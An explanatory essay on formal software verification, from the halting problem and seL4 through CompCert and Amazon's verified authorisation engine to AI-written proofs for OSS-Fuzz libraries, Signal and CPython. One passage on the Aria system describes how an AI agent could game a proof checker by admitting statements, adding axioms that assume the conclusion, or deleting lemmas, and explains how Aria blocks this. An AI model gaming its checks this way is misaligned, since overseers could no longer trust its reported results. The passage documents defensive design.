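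Textbooks usually credit this result to a 1936 paper by Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this argument in it, though Turing proved closely related results. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. In *An impossible program*, a 1965 letter to a journal, Strachey recalled hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgetting the details.

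The same limit applies to properties that matter more in practice. If we add a line that divides by zero to the end of a program that contains no division, the new program divides by zero if and only if the original reaches its end. A tool that could always predict division by zero could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single automatic method that works for every program, but proofs about particular programs, like the one for binary search, are still possible. A tool can avoid the contradiction by sometimes stopping without an answer, or by relying on a person's help. Engineers only have to verify the programs they choose to write, so if they can't prove that a reactor's control program will always respond, they can write a simpler one.

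The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states, so a tool could in principle examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### Three families of tools

The main families of verification tools differ in how much of the argument a person has to supply.

In model checking, a person describes the system and the desired property, and the tool explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it can show the exact sequence of steps that leads there. Model checking suits faults that depend on timing, because the tool tries every order of events instead of relying on chance to produce the one that causes a failure.

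The main obstacle is state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10 billion combined states, and twenty have up to 10^20. Model checkers can save work by treating equivalent states as one, but Donaldson notes that the saving depends heavily on the system's structure. Symmetry can reduce the work enormously when every computer in a network connects to every other, but it helps much less when the computers form a ring.

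Another remedy is to check a simplified version of the program. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* describes this as exhaustive testing of a version with a manageable number of cases. If the simplified version can do everything the original can, and the check finds no violations, then the original has none either. But a violation found in the simplified version may have been introduced by the simplification.

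Dafny belongs to the second family, in which the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants alongside the code and an automatic solver works out the details of the proof. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. The verifier turns the loop invariant into three questions: whether it is true at the start, whether each pass preserves it, and whether it implies the postcondition at the end. To answer the second, the solver looks for values that make the invariant true before a pass and false after it. If it proves that no such values exist, every pass preserves the invariant. Even for this tiny program, the second question is about 6,000 lines long, because it includes a large set of standard definitions.

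Solvers can be unstable, meaning that a change that makes no logical difference can cause a proof to fail or take far too long. *Example*, from the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, shows this with binary search. The proof succeeds if the programmer defines "sorted" to mean that each item is no larger than any later one. If the definition instead compares each item only with the next, the solver loops until it runs out of resources. The two definitions are equivalent for whole arrays, but binary search jumps between distant items, so the solver would have to link many neighbouring comparisons to cover each jump.

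Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured instability by shuffling the order of the statements in solver questions, producing 60,000 variants. In most of their test groups, fewer than 10% of the questions were unstable, but for Z3, a widely used solver, 29% were unstable in a group of hard questions from model checking.

Instability wastes people's time, though it does not make a false proof succeed. According to Donaldson, engineers on a verified authorisation system at Amazon Web Services reported that the problem grew with their code until it delayed releases. Some instability can be fixed. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) describes a change to how solvers apply general statements to particular cases, which reduced such failures by 94% on a set of especially unstable questions.

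With a proof assistant such as Lean, the user supplies the argument. Pant's introductory example is the theorem that joining list A to list B and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The user builds the proof with commands called tactics, which either settle a goal or break it into smaller ones. A proof assistant can handle far more intricate arguments than automatic tools can find, but the user has to find those arguments and write them down in great detail.

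That labour has been the main obstacle. Donaldson adds that people working on such a proof never know how close they are to finishing. They may discover that a small intermediate result needs an extra assumption, then have to carry that assumption through every later result that depends on the intermediate one.

### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Checking a proof can be mechanical even when finding it takes great ingenuity. Hoare observed that one can tell whether a line is a valid use of his assignment rule by comparing its form with a pattern, without understanding the program. Similarly, the kernel of a proof assistant, which is the part that checks proofs, compares each step with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

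The kernel accepts only valid proofs, so it doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a careless student, a faulty tactic or an AI model. Donaldson points out that an AI's mistakes may waste time and resources, but they cannot get an incorrect proof accepted as long as the checker works correctly. Pant notes that Lean has kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a user can check the same proof with several independent programs.

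The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one its users needed. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) treats that as a separate question, and people still have to answer it by reading the specification and every definition it relies on.

Tools built on solvers usually require more trust. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code, and verifiers generally use its answers without checking them, although researchers have found bugs in similar solvers. Shah and colleagues wrote a simpler solver, Sundance, in 13,612 lines. Whenever Sundance reports that no counterexample exists, it also produces a proof that separate programs can check. On Verus questions not used during its development, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute, compared with 97.7% for Z3 when it also had to produce proofs.

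## What hand-made proofs cost and how the verified programs fared

Premise 6 is that the effort of a proof is bearable where the stakes are high. The best evidence comes from a few substantial programs that people verified before AI could write the proofs. Their makers recorded how much work the verification took, and in one case outsiders spent years of computing time trying to make the verified program fail.

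### What the seL4 team proved

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It controls memory and passes messages between programs, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

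The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel must do, in 4,900 lines written for the proof assistant Isabelle. A middle description adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype that the kernel's designers could run on a simulated machine. The third is the C code. The team proved that the C code refines the middle description and that the middle description refines the abstract one, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

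The kernel therefore never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows a null pointer. These results also hold under attack, because the model allows other programs to do anything, including deliberately sending the kernel malformed requests.

The proofs also depend on assumptions. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code, the cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. It verified 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, and covered only single-processor machines. The team later proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct. The seL4 project still maintains test suites, partly to check the unverified code.

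Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts. This is a small example of premise 5. The advantage is modest, because a specification a third the size of a kernel's code is still a lot to read.

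### What the proof cost and what it found

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving seL4 itself | 11 |
| Proving a similar kernel with the same tools (the team's forecast) | 6 |

The whole proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems calculates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages.

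Most of the work went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. Suppose the kernel keeps its waiting programs in a list, with each entry pointing to the next and previous ones. The team had to show both that the code for adding an entry keeps those pointers consistent and that no other kernel operation could corrupt them. In the larger of the two proof steps, invariants took 80% of the effort, and showing that the two descriptions agreed took the other 20%.

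*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost of verifying seL4 at about 12 person-years and $350 per line, which comes to roughly $3 million. If that excludes the nine person-years spent on tools, adding them at the same rate would raise the cost to about $600 per line.

Whether this is expensive depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software at one of the highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. At that price, seL4 would have cost $87 million. The slides of a later talk, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), give a comparison less favorable to seL4. They put seL4 at $400 per line, an unverified kernel of the same family at $100, and Green Hills Integrity, a commercial kernel that had been through such a certification, at $1,000.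 By these figures, seL4 cost about four times as much as a kernel built by ordinary engineering, but less than one built and certified the conventional way. All these figures come from the seL4 team, and the two estimates of certification cost differ tenfold, so neither is a reliable basis for comparison.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and engineers had started adapting it to another type of processor, which exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof then exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the design or changes that somebody had forgotten to carry through, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no device needs attention, but one line of the code checked for zero.

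This comparison makes proof look somewhat better than it should, because use by students is a much weaker check than a determined testing campaign. But the team had tested the middle description fairly well, and typos made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs that the proof exposed there too.

Verification did not make the kernel slow. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel on the same board, although the 224-cycle figure came from a fast route that the team had not yet added to the verified code. In the 1970s, a group at UCLA simplified its kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower.

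### Why larger programs cost disproportionately more

A few million dollars for a proof is affordable for software that flies an airliner. But seL4 is tiny compared with most software, and the cost of a proof seems to grow faster than the size of the program.

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues) analysed the seL4 proofs and the two largest software verifications in a public archive, which together contained 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and about 215,000 lines of proof. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Other research on seL4 (summarised in *QED at Large*, 2020) found that effort is proportional to the length of the proof. A statement twice as large should therefore take about four times as much work to prove.

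seL4's invariants suggest a reason. If a program has twice as many data structures and twice as many operations, there are four times as many ways for an operation to damage a data structure, and the proof has to rule out all of them.

The main protection system at Sizewell B ran on about 100,000 lines of code, nearly twelve times as many as seL4. At $350 per line, a proof of its full behaviour would cost $35 million. If its specification were also nearly twelve times as large as seL4's, and the cost grew with the square of the specification's size, the proof would cost about $400 million. The second estimate is a crude extrapolation, because Matichuk and colleagues compared theorems within three projects, not whole systems. The owners of a nuclear power station might accept the first figure, but the second might well lead them to choose a simpler safeguard.

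By the same arithmetic, if engineers divide a system into ten equal parts and verify each one separately, each part takes a hundredth of the effort of verifying the whole, so all ten together take a tenth. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends this approach, using small components with simple specifications and relying on seL4 to keep them from interfering with each other. The saving depends on how independent the parts are, and Donaldson quotes an experience report from the seL4 project which found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable".

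### CompCert and six years of random programs

A proof about C code doesn't protect anyone if the compiler mistranslates the code. Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. Donaldson gives its size as 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages and 32,000 are the proof. That is a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler, far fewer than for seL4. Much of the difference is probably because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's language, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C code that manipulates memory directly.

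Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, the generator of random C programs that Luu gave as an example of informative testing, and used it to test CompCert and ten other compilers. The difficult part was ensuring that each program had only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 more where the compiler may choose between several behaviours, so two correct compilers can disagree about a program that depends on one of these. Csmith therefore analyses each program as it generates it and adds checks where the analysis isn't enough.

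Each program finishes by printing a number computed from its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler disagreed with the rest, it was probably wrong. This method uses voting among versions as a test oracle, so it could miss a mistake that the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson's student programs often failed together, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers differ so much internally.

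Over three years, Csmith's developers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported 202 bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers, and GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. One version of GCC, distributed with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs. Adding 10,000 Csmith-generated programs to GCC's suite raised its line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%, so a coverage report would have revealed little of what the suite was missing.

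Csmith exposed six faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All were in the front end, which reads the source program and which Leroy had not verified. In one, CompCert handled a comparison involving −1 as if numbers could not be negative. Two further bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, a separate program, rejected such instructions before they could run. There were also a handful of crashes.

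But Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time searching for wrong translations in the verified part and found none. In the other compilers, they had found bugs in the corresponding part, the optimiser, which rewrites programs to make them faster. By early 2011 Leroy had extended the proof to cover some of the faulty front end, and the version then in development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong code.

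This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because the people looking for faults had not written the proof and used the same method on every compiler. Testing also helped make LLVM more reliable. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through ten successive versions of LLVM, the newest mistranslated about two of them, whereas some older versions had mistranslated more than a thousand. LLVM's developers achieved this partly by fixing bugs that Csmith had reported, so the figure may be a weaker guide to faults that Csmith is bad at finding.

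### A verified engine at Amazon

Amazon Web Services has an authorisation engine that decides whether each request may access a customer's data. More than 200 services rely on it, and together they call it over a billion times a second. It is separate from Cedar.

By 2019 the engine's maintainers were finding it hard to be sure that a change would not alter decisions for existing customers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they replaced the engine in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The old engine was written in Java, in a style that the available verifiers could not handle, so they wrote a new one in Dafny, proved that it met a specification and translated it into Java with their own compiler. The new engine has 2,751 lines of working code and nearly five times as many lines of specification, proof and descriptions of Java's libraries.

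The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, the code and the proofs, another third into the compiler, and the rest into testing. The number of lines of proof is therefore a poor guide to the total effort.

The team needed so much testing because the right behaviour was whatever the old engine did, and nobody had written that down completely. They compared an early version of the specification with the old engine on random requests and found 13 differences. Later they ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, without acting on its decisions, and found seven more. In one case they had left fractions of a second out of the specification, thinking nobody would need them, but the old engine used them and sometimes reached a different decision. The proofs could not have revealed any of these 20 mistakes in the specification. The live comparison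 revealed no faults in the proofs or tools, although random testing had earlier found several bugs in the team's unverified compiler.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. By the formula for failure-free running, that rules out a disagreement rate above about 4.6 in 10^15 at 99% confidence, provided future requests resemble past ones. At a billion requests a second, the two engines could still disagree at that rate about once every two and a half days. Few organisations will run a larger test, and the test would have to start again after each change to the code. With the proof, the team can change the code and know that it still meets the specification, as long as their compiler translates it correctly.

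The team put the new engine into service in 2024 without incident. On average it responds in 65% less time than the old one, partly because the proof made it safer to optimise. For instance, the specification for matching text against a wildcard pattern is simple but can take exponential time to run. The team wrote a faster, much more complicated version and proved that it always gives the same result.

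The team's main difficulty was instability in Dafny's automatic solver. Most changes to the code or tools eventually broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team measured how fragile each proof was, rejected changes that made proofs much more fragile, and rewrote the worst proofs to leave less for the solver to work out. Rewriting lengthened the proofs for the part of the engine that handles text from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4.

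### Can a proof survive changes to the program?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a famous attack on formal verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this with thousands of tedious lines of proof about a program. They also argued that proofs could not keep up with programs, because programmers constantly modify real software and a tiny change can have unforeseen effects. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, they wrote that this "sounds the death knell for verification", because there was no reason to think that a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. They made no exception for air-traffic control or missile systems, because they thought verification was impossible however high the stakes.

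Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, later wrote that the paper had made some excellent observations but argued against a view held only by verification's "most naive proponents". Proof checkers can now check proofs so that people don't have to read them, but people still need to read the specification. DeMillo and his colleagues thought that the specification of an operating system or a compiler would fill volumes. seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, and the definitions of CompCert's languages take about 4,000. Each would fill one book at most, although both systems are much smaller than their mainstream equivalents.

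The argument about change is harder to dismiss. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes to seL4 cost.

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, and roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the prototype and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or 32% of the effort until then |
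| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original effort |

In seL4, a capability is a token that permits a program to do something. A reply capability permits it to answer one message, after which the kernel deletes the token. Before the team added reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many of the invariants relied on this. Now it had to do both while passing a message. Some of the old invariants were no longer true, so the team had to replace them and prove the new ones for the whole kernel.

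Even the most laborious of these changes took only about a third of the effort already spent on verification, so DeMillo and his colleagues were wrong to think that verifying a changed program might be as hard as starting again. But they were right that the effort can be far out of proportion to the size of the change. It depends on how many invariants the change disturbs, which may be hard to judge in advance. Klein and colleagues add that code that already meets its specification doesn't need bug fixes, which are a common kind of change.

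CompCert is an easier case because the C language changes slowly. A C compiler's specification is therefore far more stable than a billing system's, and Leroy could extend the proof to the front end without starting over. Amazon's engine changes often, which is why its maintainers turned to proof. Before releasing a change, they can show that an optimisation leaves every decision the same or that a new feature doesn't affect existing customers. Their broken proofs do support the 1979 argument in an unexpected way, because trivial edits sometimes broke the proof but not the program. Repairing such proofs took days or weeks, and AI has since begun to do some of that work.

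So the objection remains strong for a program whose purpose changes every week. Software for reactors and aircraft usually changes much more slowly, and its developers already have to repeat a lot of testing after each change.

### Replacing tests with proofs in aviation

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that verification, mostly by testing, can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of an aviation software project. DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C guidance, lets developers replace some of the required tests with formal verification, such as proofs.

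Developers normally must measure how much of the code their tests run. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks. Developers must show that they have proved every requirement and can justify each assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce. They must show that the requirements define an output for every possible input. They must check that each output depends only on the inputs it should. Finally, they must look for code that serves no requirement, and under the guidance they should do this by review rather than rely on a formal tool.

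Airbus had been working this way since 2002. The guidance did not yet provide for it, but the certification authorities had agreed to it. Airbus calls the method unit proof and used it for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer first writes a precondition and a postcondition for each small function. After someone has written the function in C, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it meets them, and an engineer examines whatever the tool cannot prove.

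According to Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, unit proof takes less effort overall than the unit testing it replaced, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. DeMillo and his colleagues predicted the opposite. The functions are small and the process is highly automated, so engineers can mostly just rerun the tool after a change.

Programs still need plenty of testing after unit proof. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) explains that the tool examines each function separately, so it misses faults that arise when one function relies on behaviour that another doesn't provide. Airbus tests the assembled program for these faults, and for timing and interaction with the hardware. The proofs are also about the C code, so Airbus's engineers have to check separately that the compiler has preserved what they proved. This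 check is sensible, because Csmith found silent mistranslations in several compilers routinely used for safety-critical systems.

Airbus could also verify far larger programs when it tried to prove less about them. Souyris and colleagues describe Astrée, a tool for proving only that a program will never have an error such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Its developers tailored it to one family of flight-control programs, for which it can analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms.

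## What AI-written proofs have changed

The seL4 proof took about half a person-day of expert work for every line of the kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) cited that figure to explain why so few companies prove anything about their software. He predicted that AI would make proofs cheap enough for everyday use. Within a year, one project had used AI to write about 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 team had written.

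Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues that a proof is worth its price only if the bugs it removes would have cost more. Suppose the bugs in a 10,000-line program would cost $1 million over its lifetime. At seL4's $350 per line, a proof would cost $3.5 million, so it would be cheaper to live with the bugs. At a tenth of that price, the proof would cost $350,000, less than the bugs would. Kleppmann adds that users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs.

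When a failure could be catastrophic, a small program may be worth proving even at the old price, and cheaper proof mainly lets engineers attempt larger programs. An estimate scaled up from the cost of proving seL4 put a full proof of Sizewell B's main protection system at $35 million to $400 million. A tenfold saving would reduce the higher figure to $40 million.

Kleppmann thought AI was especially well suited to writing proofs, because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. AI also increases the need for proof, because it writes more code than people can carefully review. He expected full automation within a few years, after which the hard part would be writing the right specification.

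When Kleppmann wrote this, an expert still had to guide the AI. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a proof checker. This version could complete many complex proof steps independently, but it needed a person to act as its "project manager".

In July 2025, engineers at Category, a company that develops blockchain software, proved without AI help that any transaction their network accepts will be able to pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, they guess that newer AI agents could do more than 95% of it. They have not tested this guess by redoing the proof, but they know from doing it how hard it was.

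Donaldson dates the change to late 2025, when he began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With its help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

### Theorems that people had already proved

Researchers had been testing how well AI could write proofs for years, mostly on theorems from existing projects in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) collected earlier results and compared them with those of the paper's own system, Aria.

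| Year | System | Source of the theorems | Theorems tried | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ASTactic | CoqGym, a collection from many projects | 13,137 | 12.2% |
| 2020 | Proverbot9001 | CompCert | 501 | 19.4% |
| 2024 | PALM | CoqGym | 10,842 | 40.4% |
| 2024 | COPRA | CompCert | 118 | 48.3% |
| 2025 | Rango | CoqStoq, another collection | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| 2026 | Aria | Iris | 4,257 | 100% |

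The rows are not strictly comparable, because the theorems differ and the first two figures exclude help from automatic solvers. Aria's theorems were probably the hardest, since a single lemma in Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, can take an expert hours or days to prove. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that stop two threads from changing the same data at once. It proved all 318 theorems in a collection where earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

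Aria is a simple system that gives Claude Code a whole lemma to prove and doesn't prescribe a method. Earlier systems made the AI follow a fixed strategy, such as choosing one proof step at a time. Rocq checks each proof, and if one fails, Aria sends back the error and the unfinished goal. The agent can try up to 30 times.

Most of Aria's own rules exist to prevent cheating. An agent could use Rocq's "Admitted" command to get a statement accepted without a proof, add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or delete the lemma it was supposed to prove. Rocq's kernel would not detect the deletion, since it checks only what it receives. Aria therefore blocks such commands and confirms that every original lemma is still present and unchanged.

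A perfect score still leaves some doubt, because Iris has been public since 2015 and the model may have seen many of these proofs during training. Kan and colleagues partly address this by testing Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, which nobody had yet ported from Rocq. Aria proved all of them, although the Rocq originals were available.

The other reason for doubt is that experts had already broken the whole argument into 4,257 steps and put them in a workable order. Choosing the steps is much of the work in a new proof.

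A result from mathematics suggests that AI can do the detailed work of formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude followed a 129-page human proof but had to fill in an enormous amount of detail, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and produced 13 million lines of Lean. By comparison, the 200,000-line proof of the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years, including work on its tools.

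### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The largest demonstration of AI-written proofs for software so far comes from Anthropic and a company named Theorem. They started with the harnesses that developers had written for OSS-Fuzz. Each takes a sequence of bytes from the fuzzer, passes it to a library and exits.

To turn this test into a theorem, one keeps the harness and replaces the generated inputs with the words "every input". The theorem is roughly this:

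*For every sequence of bytes shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program that exits normally has not crashed, made a memory-safety error or failed an assertion. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of this kind for 123 libraries, which have 239 entry points (harnesses) in total. The number of possible inputs to each entry point has more than 150 million digits.

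A proof covers every input by using an invariant, as in the proof of binary search. Suppose a library reads quoted text by moving along the input until it reaches the closing quotation mark. The invariant is that its position never passes the end of the input. If the code checks for the end before each step, every step preserves the invariant. If it doesn't, the proof fails at that step, and the reason it fails shows that the dangerous input is one with no closing mark. To find the same bug, a fuzzer would have to generate such an input and detect the read past the end.

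The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, calls this the main advantage of the method, because developers don't have to rewrite existing code in a language made for verification. Working on machine code also means the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct. If the compiler mistranslates a line of C in a way that causes a crash, the theorem about the machine code is false, so nobody can prove it.

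But most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so the machine code they run differs from the code in the proofs. A mistake in the C source would usually appear in both, but a mistake that a compiler makes only for another processor would not appear in the code in the proofs.

Working with machine code also makes the proofs extremely long. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. One program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. For cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, 391 lines of C required about 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4, though the cJSON proof establishes much less, only that the program doesn't crash.

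At the seL4 team's pace, writing 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. The actual saving is smaller, since an expert would have written a far shorter proof, but no one would have paid experts to verify 123 free libraries.

### Faults that the fuzzers had missed

According to OpenNET, the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the libexpat library, meant that certain inputs could cause a write past the end of a block of memory. These libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, so comparing proof with fuzzing on them is a fairly demanding test of proof.

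One of the faults appeared only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers tend to use short inputs because they can run many more of them in the same time, and a search among short inputs would never have found this fault. A proof also covers long inputs, because its invariant must hold for every length up to the limit.

The 64 MB limit still matters because the overflow in Bentley's binary search needs an array of about a billion items, which takes up far more memory than that. If a library used that search on its own input, this theorem could be true and the library would still have the fault.

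Anthropic and Theorem also planted seven faults as a test. Random testing missed five and proof missed none. Seven is a small sample, and planted faults may not resemble natural ones. If a fault makes a theorem false, no proof of the theorem can exist, so proof can miss a planted fault only if the theorem does not rule it out or the model of the machine omits something relevant. The result is therefore mild evidence that the theorems and the model are sound, and strong evidence that random testing misses faults.

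The theorems also share the fuzzers' main weakness, their oracle (the check that decides whether a run has failed). A library that reads "100" as "10" and exits normally satisfies the theorem. A harness also calls only some of a library's functions, so the proof doesn't cover faults in the others.

Anthropic and Theorem went further in two cases. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Claude also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python and used the Verus verifier to prove that the interpreter matches a specification of Python's behavior.

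Python has no exact written definition, so the specification might have been wrong. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and CPython, the standard program for running Python code. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the rest were known special cases. Amazon's engineers had compared their new authorisation engine with the old one for the same reason.

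### Proving that Signal's messages stay private

A messaging program can run for years without crashing and still reveal everyone's messages. Ruling this out requires a specification of secrecy, which Google DeepMind attempted for Signal, a widely used encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved four security properties of Signal's own library, libsignal.

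Handshake secrecy means that when two people start a conversation, no one else can learn the key they agree on. Authentication means that each is really talking to the other. With forward secrecy, an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

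A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification in Lean. A separate formal model defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the processor architecture used in most phones. Other agents then search for proofs on their own. Lean's kernel checks each proof against the specification that people approved, so a prover agent can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the company's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. The trusted lines would fill about 450 pages and the proofs well over 100,000, if printed at the density implied by the seL4 team's estimate of 3,500 pages for its own proof.

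This illustrates premise 5. Nobody needs to read the 100,000 pages, because the proof assistant's kernel has checked them. People need to read only 450 pages, but that is still a lot of logic to read carefully. seL4's abstract specification is less than a fifth as long, although the seL4 proof also relies on other definitions, such as its model of C.

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that these are the first proofs to connect the security of a widely used protocol with its unmodified code. Earlier proofs usually stopped at the protocol's design, so a programmer could still make mistakes implementing a sound design. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified program is a small harness that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proofs don't cover the rest of the library or the app on a user's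 phone.

Some of the proofs also assume perfect cryptography. In these symbolic proofs, nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. This assumption makes it much easier to examine every way an attacker could intercept, replay or recombine messages, but if someone broke the underlying cipher, the proofs would be of no use even though they would still be valid. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore give computational proofs as well. These treat messages as strings of bits and put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, under the more realistic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

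The team also tested the method by putting two old faults back into the code. Faults that programmers actually made are a better test than invented ones, but two cases can't establish much about other faults.

### Letting AI write the specification too

Fuzz tests supplied most of the specification for OSS-Fuzz's libraries, and cryptographers had spent years defining what the Signal protocol should guarantee. Most programs have no comparable source for a specification.

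Syme, a principal researcher at GitHub Next, built Lean Squad, a system in which AI agents study a program, decide what it ought to do, write that down in Lean and prove it, with almost no human involvement (*Lean Squad*, April 2026). On three existing programs, it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because a theorem can be true and establish very little, for instance that a function for setting a drone's altitude always returns a number. When an agent chooses both the theorem and the proof, someone still has to read the theorem to find out whether it matters.

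*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied functions from CPython, a large existing system, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only when an agent that had not written the copy accepted the work.

By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed. They make up 16% of the parts of CPython that need checking, with coverage ranging from 9% of the standard library to all of the grammar rules. The Lean files contain 613,318 lines and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

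For example, the Lean copy of the function that counts how many numbers are in a range uses arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64, as the C code does. Bentley's proof of binary search did not account for this wraparound.

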